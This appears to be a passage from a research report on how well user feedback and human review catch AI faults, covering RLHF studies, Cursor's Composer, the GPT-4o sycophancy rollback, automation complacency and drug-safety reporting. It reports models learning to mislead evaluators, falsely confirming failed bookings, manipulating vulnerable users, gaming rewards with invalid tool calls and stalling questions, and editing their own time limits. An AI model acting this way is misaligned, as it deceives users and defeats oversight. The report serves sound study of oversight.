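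In the question-answering task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, hired through a freelancing site, had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one built from judgements on this type of task and a general one built from chatbot comparisons.

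| Setting | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In one setting the evaluators did worse than chance, since tossing a coin would have given an error rate of 50% on the questions. The models' actual accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, the share of wrong answers that evaluators rejected fell from 59.0% to 34.9%. A developer who counted rejections would have seen 41% fewer for the same number of errors.

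The evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the programs written after RLHF, spending 558 seconds compared with 540 before and writing slightly more tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its fault was easier to find.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reward model had scored arguments about a story without access to the story. The version of the story given to the model in training was so short that, in about 86–88% of examples, it did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model could still earn reward in those cases by making its answer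 sound correct.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, but used a newer model, gave the full story to both the model and its judge, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model but still left out part of the story, accuracy stayed near chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It had also capped the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

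In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique, the original researchers said that truncation is common in popular training software. They had deliberately withheld the story from the judge, because real people with little time cannot check every answer against a long text.

The critique greatly weakens the question-answering result as evidence about RLHF with well-informed annotators, but weakens it less as evidence about feedback from people who cannot check the answer. A reward model without the story is in much the same position as the user in the installation example, who has only the log, or someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract they haven't read. The size of the effect for such users is unknown, and the programming figures need to be checked with a clean rerun.

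### Simulated users who rewarded harmful answers

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied ratings from users instead of hired annotators. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another small model of its time, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users whom other language models played. There were four settings:

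| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the trained chatbot did |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting something harmful that the user wanted to do, such as using drugs | Encouraged it |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claimed success, or discouraged the trip |
| Advice about trying something harmful | The user tried it and had a good experience | Left out the drawbacks |
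| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Endorsed extreme views |

The booking setting closely resembles the hidden installation error. The simulated user cannot see that the booking tool failed, so a false confirmation gets a better rating than an honest report of the failure.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also varied how many users rewarded harmful answers. When only 2% did, the model still learned to encourage those users while behaving properly with the rest. It identified them from cues in the conversation, such as a description of the user as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The researchers report that the result did not depend on those particular cues.

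Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. Even when every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change. When only 2% of users rewarded them, the trained model scored about the same as the original. The tests used general prompts without the cues that triggered the behaviour, so more prompts of the same kind would not have helped.

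Sampling actual conversations would work better. If 2% of conversations contained the harmful behaviour, a random sample of 150 would have a 95% chance of including at least one, though the reviewer would still have to recognise it. When Williams and colleagues used a language model to review conversations, it caught the overt harm in the therapy and political settings but often missed the subtler harm in the other two.

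The attempted fixes had mixed results. In the therapy setting, adding conventional safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved scores on the public tests. In the booking setting, a second model filtered out harmful conversations before training. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but instead raised doubts about whether the user should travel, which could prevent complaints about failed bookings by persuading users to stay at home.

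In terms of the earlier fault-mix model, the filter replaced a visible fault with a hidden one. Someone would probably have discovered the false confirmation at the airport.

Training also increased problematic behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. This suggests the effect was not limited to one small model, though the Gemma 2 models are now old too.

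### How much does it matter that the users were simulated?

The experiments with simulated users show what training on a certain kind of feedback does to a model, but not how many real people would give that feedback. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their users were unrealistic, especially the ones who tried something harmful and always enjoyed it. They argue that a small minority of users giving such feedback is enough to produce the effect, and that repeatedly releasing such a model to real people would be costly and might be unethical. They also cite the human evaluations by Wen and colleagues, but these are weaker support now because Carroll, who co-led the simulated-user study, and others later found the flaws in Wen and colleagues' training.

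Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on what happens when people use it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, daily.dev's summary of Cursor's account, reports that the company releases a new version as often as every five hours.

Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes two ways the company's agent, Composer, learned to avoid bad ratings. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool request, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer then began sending invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures did not count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written.

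Clarifying questions are a much less useful sign of uncertainty once a model learns to ask them to avoid a penalty. But Cursor found both problems, and it describes attempted reward hacks as useful bug reports. Such tricks are easier to find in coding tasks than in marriage advice, because a malformed request leaves a record.

Cursor's account shows that a deployed model can learn to exploit gaps in real users' feedback. The problem was much milder than in the simulation, since nobody manipulated a vulnerable user and the account does not show the agent treating a minority of users differently. According to daily.dev, the retraining also reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and produced a 2.28% increase in the share of edits that users kept. Those gains may be real, but if Cursor used the same signals as rewards, it needs a separate measure to confirm them.

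### How people rate an answer that flatters them

Experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, suggest that real people usually don't punish flattery. This weakens the objection to simulated users, which rests partly on the possibility that real people might.

The researchers first tested 11 leading models on questions about personal matters. On average, the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

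They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

People who got the supportive version rated themselves 25–62% more "in the right", depending on the experiment, and were 10–28% less willing to apologise or put things right. They also rated the replies about 9–15% higher in quality. They were 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions in the two experiments for which Cheng and colleagues report percentages.

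Participants trusted a reply less when told that an AI had written it, but it changed their view of the conflict as much as when they thought a person had written it. Some described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair. People who believe an opinion is impartial are unlikely to report it as biased.

For this kind of harm, higher ratings came with worse outcomes. This fits the earlier finding that users gave Claude more thumbs-ups than usual in conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or actions.

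The experiments have important limits. They included no neutral reply for comparison, so participants may have been marking down criticism as much as rewarding praise. Each live chat relied on one person's account of a conflict, and some of those people may have been in the right. The researchers also measured intentions straight after a single conversation. A user who later loses a friend might rate the advice differently, but the original thumbs-up may already be part of the training data by then.

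### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Many of these problems appeared in a product used by millions of people when OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the company came to release it.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much they contributed.

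Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's usual automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their ratings and behaviour with those of users on the old one. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's launch process had no test specifically for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

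Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' approval. If training on thumbs-ups produces a model that gets more thumbs-ups, a test that counts thumbs-ups will favour it, whether or not its advice is good. An average can also hide a serious problem. Suppose a new version pleases 10% of users a little more and gives dangerous encouragement to 1%. The average rating could rise even if everyone in the 1% objected, and the experiments on flattery suggest that many of them would be pleased.

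The problem surfaced within days of the update's release. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

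The ratings had hidden the fault before launch, and complaints helped to expose it within days. Both came from the same kinds of users, but a rating records whether one person liked one answer, while a public complaint can come from someone who has seen a friend's conversation or a stranger's screenshot and has no stake in the flattery. The update also reached so many people at once that even a small share of alarmed users could produce many complaints.

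This fault was also unusually easy to spot and share. If the model had only taken users' sides in ordinary quarrels, as the chatbots in Cheng and colleagues' experiments did, users would have had little to post about. The quick rollback is good evidence that public complaints can catch a conspicuous fault, but very weak evidence that they would catch a subtle one.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. The sycophancy tests address a known fault, but OpenAI acknowledged that its testing will sometimes lag behind what it learns from real use. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try new versions early, though these users may like flattery as much as anyone else.

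OpenAI's promise to give more weight to expert testers may matter most. The testers' vague discomfort was the only pre-launch warning that OpenAI describes, and their job was to look for problems that ratings might miss.

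## Do people notice fewer faults when a system is usually right?

Unlike OpenAI's expert testers, who were looking for problems, most users are trying to get something else done and check the AI's work along the way, if at all. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have worried since at least the 1980s that people watch a machine less carefully once it usually works. Their experiments broadly support this, though the best-known one found something slightly different.

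### Watching a machine that usually works

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people a simple flight simulation. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions. The system missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to catch those themselves. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

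After about 20 minutes, people with the unchanging system were catching substantially fewer of its failures. The researchers called this complacency.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on a 24-person experiment of the same design. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, of which the system caught 14 at high reliability (87.5%) and 9 at low reliability (56.25%). People whose system alternated between the two levels were soon catching more than 80% of its failures, while detection stayed low in the group whose system kept the same reliability throughout. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up with the other group.

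The share of faults people noticed did not differ significantly between an unchanging system that caught 87.5% of malfunctions and one that caught 56.25%. So the experiment shows that people pay less attention when automation's reliability stays constant, but it doesn't show that their attention falls further as the automation gets more reliable. The researchers thought complacency could also cause problems at 99% reliability, but they didn't test a system that reliable.

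The effect also depended on people having other tasks. When the 1993 participants only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the system was. A paid reviewer with nothing else to do might therefore stay more alert than an ordinary user. Training alone doesn't seem to be enough, though. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from 2026, recounts simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when the automation was wrong, even when they had the correct information in front of them.

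### Looking for something rare

If an AI system is usually right, its faults are rare, and people are more likely to miss things when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 by having people search cluttered images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

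Fleck and Mitroff replicated the result in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), in which 20 people looked for tools among toys, clothes and other objects. Misses rose from 10% to 31% as the share of images with a tool fell from 50% to 2%. But the half of participants who had a key to reverse their previous answer missed only 10% of the rare tools. They had often seen the tool and pressed "absent" out of habit.

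Other work suggests that an undo key would not always help. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, most misses of rare targets happen because people give up before looking at the target. Fleck and Mitroff's participants answered in under three seconds on average, so they could easily have pressed the wrong key by accident. An undo key would not help someone who skims a long report and never reaches the wrong figure, because they would not know there was anything to correct.

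The effect may be even stronger for extremely rare targets. Mitroff and Biggs studied a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Evidence from medicine is mixed. *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, in Scientific American, suggested that rarity might explain about half of the cancers missed in breast screening. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large 2003 study of radiologists that found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, so the laboratory miss rates probably do not carry over to slow, careful review. They may apply better to someone approving dozens of an agent's commands in an afternoon.

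### Why people fail to flag a fault

People may fail to flag a fault because they cannot tell it from good work, or because they want to be surer before they speak up. Signal detection theory has a measure for each.

The theory treats every answer as giving the user some impression of wrongness. Faulty answers make a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The user flags any answer whose impression exceeds a threshold. Let H be the share of faulty answers that the user flags, and F the share of good answers that the user flags by mistake. If the impressions in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, then:

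d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two groups, and a lower value means the user finds them harder to tell apart. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the groups, and a higher value means the user demands stronger evidence.

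Suppose a reviewer starts out flagging 84% of faulty answers and 16% of good ones. Either kind of change can reduce the first figure to 69%:

| | Faulty answers flagged | Good answers flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Stricter threshold | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Poorer discrimination | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |

A developer who counts only missed faults cannot distinguish the last two rows. Counting false alarms as well would distinguish them, because false alarms fall when people become stricter about what they call a fault and rise here when people lose the ability to judge.

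Fleck and Mitroff published both error rates, so the formulas can be applied to the participants who had no undo key:

| Images with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Misses tripled while discrimination stayed the same. The figures are group averages, and the last row rests on about six false alarms, so the close match in discrimination is probably partly due to chance. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes the same general pattern, in which rarity usually lowers both hits and false alarms. Cox adds that people seem to stop searching sooner when targets are rare. The value of c alone does not separate the effect of demanding more evidence from the effect of giving up early.

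A stricter threshold can be perfectly sensible. To keep the total cost of mistakes down, a person should flag an answer only when the evidence favours a fault by at least this ratio, where p is the share of answers that are faulty:

required evidence = (1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

When the share of faulty outputs falls from 10% to 1%, the odds against any given output being faulty rise from 9 to 1 to 99 to 1. A user of the better system should therefore want eleven times as much evidence before complaining, unless missing a fault has also become more harmful.

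If people's threshold for flagging a fault is too strict, a developer can make flagging easier, let people reverse a hasty approval, or change how often they see faults. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback. False alarms also rose, as the theory predicts when people lower their threshold.

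Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tried a similar remedy on a platform where people label medical images. One in five of the unlabelled images showed a cancerous blood cell. The researchers mixed in images with known answers to give people feedback, and either 20% or 50% of these showed a cancerous cell. People missed fewer cancerous cells with the 50% mix, and also when they gave a probability instead of a yes or no. In the team's reanalysis of older laboratory data, individuals missed 51.1% of cancerous cells when only 10% of the images showed one. A majority vote of seven people did no better, because they all tended to err in the same direction.

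None of this helps much with poor discrimination. Someone who cannot tell a sound contract clause from a bad one will only raise more false alarms if urged to speak up. That person needs better evidence, such as the source of each claim, a test to run or an expert's opinion. Training on user approval can make wrong answers more convincing, and so harder to tell from right ones.

### When it pays to check less

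Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much checking is worth the time. In the model, checking takes longer the more faults a person wants to find, and each fault that slips through has a cost later. With a fault that takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if it escapes, checking stops paying once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty. Above that level, a person who knows the error rate and checks optimally lets the same number of faults through however good the AI is:

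| Faulty drafts per 1,000 | Minutes spent checking each draft | Faults caught | Faults that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.3 | 91.5 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Between the first row and the third, the number of faults people catch falls by 98%, but the number they miss doesn't fall, even though nobody in this example is careless. If a company learned only about the faults people caught, its product would look nearly perfect.

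People who overestimate the AI miss more faults. If they think it errs a tenth as often as it does, and still check a little, they miss ten times as many. Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* tests this, but with an AI model as the reviewer. When the reviewer was told that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. It is unknown whether people would react as sharply.

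Paying reviewers for accurate work doesn't easily solve the problem. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI improves. Suppose a reviewer values the effort of checking an output at $1, and checking catches half the faults. If 10% of outputs are faulty, checking raises the chance of a correct result by 5 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if the bonus for a correct result is at least $20. At a 1% fault rate, the bonus must be at least $200. Paying people to catch planted faults would avoid this, because the employer controls how many faults are planted.

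### People reviewing AI's work

In a 2024 *Nature* study, Zhou and colleagues found that larger language models trained to follow instructions dodged fewer questions than early models but more often gave plausible wrong answers. Even on the easiest questions, the models made some errors and people did not reliably spot them. In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release about the study, one of the researchers concluded that user supervision "is not the solution". Current models make far fewer errors, so the study is better evidence about people's judgement than about today's error rates.

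*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and did about equally badly with false statements and missing information. The experiment doesn't show that they would have caught a larger share if the AI had been less reliable.

AI assistance can direct code reviewers' attention to the wrong places. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. With these reviews, the developers found more minor problems but not a greater number of serious ones, and they saved no time.

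In the closest thing to a complacency experiment with a current agent, Anthropic showed each paid tester one obviously dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Anyone who read the command would have seen the danger, so the drop is more likely to come from inattention or a higher bar for blocking than from trouble telling dangerous commands from safe ones. However, each tester saw only one such command, and those who reached 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check.

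Whether people notice faults may depend as much on tiredness as on trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that those who considered monitoring an agent more demanding were also more likely to say they approved code they did not fully understand. A more reliable agent might make monitoring less demanding, or it might lead people to run more agents at once.

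### Has attention vanished or moved?

In Anthropic's usage data, newer users of Claude Code let it run without approving any individual action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often than newer users do. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

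This reading is reasonable, because someone who approves every step can stop a bad one by refusing it, which doesn't count as an interruption. But a higher interruption rate doesn't show that people catch a larger share of faults. Users made only 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or a correction. They made another 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some because they already had what they needed. A longer turn also gives the user more chances to interrupt, so the rate per action may have risen less than the rate per turn, or not at all.

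Users also seem to choose what to scrutinise. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Much of that gap may reflect taste, since people have more opinions about plans than about commands that list files.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, provides better evidence that users are still paying attention. Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, and did so about as often when they left all the coding to the agent as when they shared it. Their interruption rate was stable over time.

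In the same data, this attention did little to prevent hidden faults. Code written entirely by agents introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the work and 0.12 when people worked alone. The projects and users differed, so the agents may not account for the whole gap. Users who had the agent write all the code objected as often as the others, but more vulnerabilities got into their code. A vulnerability usually doesn't stop a program from working, and people mostly object to faults they can see.

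### Why corrections disappear

People who do part of a task themselves find faults without looking for them. Suppose an analyst builds a sales report one formula at a time with an assistant, and the assistant picks the wrong column. The next formula gives an odd total, so the analyst replaces the earlier formula and reruns the sheet. The deleted formula and its replacement are error traces, even though the analyst wasn't trying to review the work or report a fault.

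An agent that builds the whole report removes these chances to notice a fault. If each of ten steps gives the analyst an independent 10% chance of happening to notice the wrong column, the analyst has a 65% chance of noticing it at some point (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the analyst sees only the finished report and has one such chance, the probability is 10%. The log then contains only the request, the report and perhaps a message thanking the agent, even though the fault is still there.

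Agents already do most of this intermediate work in coding. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do in a Claude Code session, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each prompt sets off around ten actions. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Agents may have been writing better code, or fixing more of their own mistakes before anyone saw them. People were also using the tool for more writing and data analysis, which lowers that share even if the number of repair sessions stays the same.

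The agent's own log is only a partial substitute, since a wrong choice doesn't always cause an error. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) give an example from tests of an automated research system by the company Sakana AI. When an experiment hit its time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. A scientist running the experiment by hand would have hit the limit and had to decide what to do, but with the agent, someone has to find the edit in the log and realise that it matters.

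Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory testing agents and argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones. Their fieldwork shows how a finished result can conceal shortcuts and mismatched data, but it does not compare how well people oversee more and less reliable agents.

Fewer traces also mean a longer wait before a new problem stands out from the usual variation in the count.

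### Do experienced users learn where to look?

People learn which mistakes a system tends to make, and this is the best reason to expect oversight to hold up. A lawyer who has caught a chatbot inventing cases will check the citations and skim the rest. That lawyer may spend less time checking than a beginner and still find more faults.

Anthropic's data offer some support. Among coding sessions that ran into visible trouble, 15% of those with expert users ended in verified success, compared with 4% of those with novices. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code, while more knowledgeable users abandoned 5–7%. But Anthropic used a model to rate expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude, so a user who missed Claude's mistakes was less likely to count as an expert. The comparison also covers only sessions with visible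 trouble, so it cannot show whether experts find hidden faults.

Learning where to look also requires failures to learn from. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a workplace in which people gain skill by dealing with cases the AI gets wrong and lose it by leaving cases to the AI. To keep their skill constant, they must work on this share of cases themselves:

h = γ / (φ × π + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from failures, and γ is how fast unused skill fades. If φ is ten times γ, people must handle half the cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 91% when it fails 1% of the time. People may also learn from checking correct answers, which lowers the share they must handle, but that share still rises as the AI improves as long as they learn less from a correct answer than from a failure.

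What people learn may also go out of date. A lawyer who checks only citations will miss the error if the next model gets every citation right but misreads the limitation period. Players of the baggage-screening game seemed to learn which items were common and pay less attention to the rest, which is efficient but makes rare items easier to miss.

Experienced users probably catch more of the faults they have met before. A developer could test whether they also catch more unfamiliar faults by planting both kinds in work that beginners and experienced users review, and recording each group's catches and false alarms. If the experienced users caught more of the unfamiliar faults without raising more false alarms, the developer would have good reason to give more weight to an experienced user's report of no faults than to a beginner's.

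## What do voluntary drug-safety reports catch, and what do they miss?

Doctors report only a small fraction of the bad drug reactions that closer study finds, even though they are better placed than most people to report a product's faults. They are trained to recognise a bad reaction, they often see the same patient again, and drug regulators have been asking them for reports since the 1960s. Their reports have exposed some dangerous drugs within months of launch, but did far less to expose rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx. It was on the market for five years before its maker withdrew it for causing heart attacks and strokes.

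### From one doctor's letter to six million reports a year

Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1956 as a sedative and a treatment for morning sickness, and was soon sold in more than 50 countries. By 1959 German doctors were seeing babies with phocomelia, a rare malformation of the limbs. In 1961 William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, wrote to *The Lancet* linking the drug to birth defects. The drug affected about 12,000 infants, and 40% of them died, according to *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*, a review of drug-safety monitoring.

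McBride had noticed that the rate of malformations, normally about 1.5% of babies, reached 20% when the mother had taken thalidomide, according to *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*. Governments then set up systems to collect this kind of observation routinely. Britain started its Yellow Card scheme in the mid-1960s, and in 1968 ten countries founded a World Health Organization programme to pool their reports. By 2019 the programme had 165 member countries, according to *WHODrug*, and they send their reports to a shared database called VigiBase.

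In the United States, a patient or doctor can report a suspected reaction to the FDA or to the manufacturer. A federal regulation, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (eCFR), requires the manufacturer to pass on the reports it receives, within 15 days if the event is both serious and unexpected. Serious events include death, hospitalisation, lasting disability and birth defects, and an event is unexpected if the drug's label does not list it. Everything else goes into a periodic report, quarterly for the first three years after approval and annual after that. So once a reaction is on the label, the 15-day deadline no longer applies to further reports of it, even if they are becoming more frequent.

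The reports now go into the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which the FDA launched in March 2026 to replace seven separate databases. Those databases received about 6 million reports a year, covering vaccines, medical devices, food and other products as well as drugs. The new system publishes reports as they arrive instead of every quarter.

FDA staff search the reports for safety signals, which are patterns that suggest a possible harm and deserve investigation. The agency publishes a list of potential signals every quarter. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* states that listing a drug does not mean the agency has found that it causes the harm. After investigating, the agency may change the label, ask for more data, take the drug off the market or do nothing.

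Sometimes very few reports are enough to get a drug withdrawn or its label changed. The painkiller bromfenac left the US market in 1998, months after its approval, because doctors had reported severe and often fatal liver injuries. In 2000, the FDA received four reports of a serious bone marrow condition within four months of approving the antibiotic linezolid, and these led to a warning on the drug's label. FDA's *The Public’s Stake in Adverse Event Reporting* also describes a product for stopping bleeding during surgery that could swell and press on the spinal cord. Its label changed after a single report of a paralysed patient.

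### How much goes unreported

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that measured how many reactions go unreported. Researchers in those studies searched intensively for reactions, then checked how many had been reported. In the median study, 94% were unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

Serious reactions did somewhat better in some settings:

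| Studies | Reactions | Median share unreported |
|---|---|---|
| General practice | All | 95% |
| General practice | More serious or severe | 80% |
| Hospitals | More serious or severe | 95% |
| Specific serious reactions to specific drugs | Serious or severe | 85% |

The comparison by seriousness rests on only five general-practice studies and five hospital studies, so the gap between 80% and 95% may not mean much. More recent British estimates are similar. *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals* cites estimates that 10% of serious reactions and 2–4% of other reactions are reported.

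The number of reports is a poor guide to the number of harms because estimates of under-reporting vary widely. At the median estimate of 94% unreported, the channel catches 6% of reactions, so 60 reports would represent 1,000 reactions. At 82% unreported, they would represent about 330, and at 98%, they would represent 3,000. An analyst who doesn't know which figure applies to a particular drug could be wrong by a factor of nine, and a quarter of the studies lie beyond each end of that range.

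The 94% probably also understates the problem for some harms. Even an intensive search usually counts a reaction only if somebody judges that the drug may have caused it. If a patient has a heart attack and neither the doctor nor the researcher suspects the painkiller, the heart attack does not count as an unreported reaction.

### Why doctors and patients don't report

In 1976 a researcher named Inman proposed a list of reasons why doctors fail to report, which became known as the "seven deadly sins". García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, used an expanded version of the list to sort the findings of 65 studies. The last column below covers only the studies that mentioned the reason:

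| Reason | Studies that mentioned it | Typical share of respondents who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what to report, or how ("ignorance") | 86% | 38% |
| Lack of time or interest, or putting it off ("lethargy") | 85% | 33% |
| Believing that drugs on the market are safe and their serious reactions already known ("complacency") | 46% | 29% |
| Reluctance to report a mere suspicion ("diffidence") | 45% | 27% |
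| Believing it is nearly impossible to know which drug was responsible ("insecurity") | 34% | 34% |
| Having no form to hand | 34% | 37% |
| Fear of legal trouble | 29% | 20% |

Regulators can address several of these reasons because they concern the act of reporting. Training helps, although García-Abeijon and colleagues found that its effect wears off. Reducing paperwork may help more. In 2010, a team at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston built a system that sent reports to the FDA directly from doctors' electronic notes. According to The Scientist's *How Safe Is Your Medicine Cabinet*, 26 clinicians who had filed no reports in the previous year filed 217 in five months. This is strong evidence that they had been seeing reportable reactions, but it doesn't show how many of the new reports were useful.

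The Swedish physician Mikael Hoffmann disputes that doctors are simply too busy to report drug reactions. In *Rethinking ADR reporting in clinical practice*, an episode of the podcast Drug Safety Matters, he argues that reporting campaigns fail because they ignore what motivates doctors, which is caring for the patient in front of them. He would instead improve how health records document drug reactions. The Boston result fits either explanation, since the system saved time and made reporting part of the notes doctors already write.

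Diffidence and insecurity are harder to fix because they involve doubt about whether a drug caused the harm. A doctor who reports only when reasonably sure of the cause will report some unusual liver failures but almost no heart attacks.

Patients gave similar reasons for not reporting adverse reactions in the 13 studies reviewed in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023). In ten studies, 11% to 73% of patients gave reasons classed as ignorance. Complacency was a reason in six studies, and lethargy in six. Some patients thought reporting was the doctor's job, or saw no point once the reaction had passed or they had stopped taking the drug. In three studies, better-educated people were more likely to report, so patient reports to regulators may over-represent them.

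Both reviews rest on surveys. People can answer survey questions only about reporting in general or about reactions they remember, so they can't explain why they failed to report a reaction they never suspected.

### Finding a signal without a denominator

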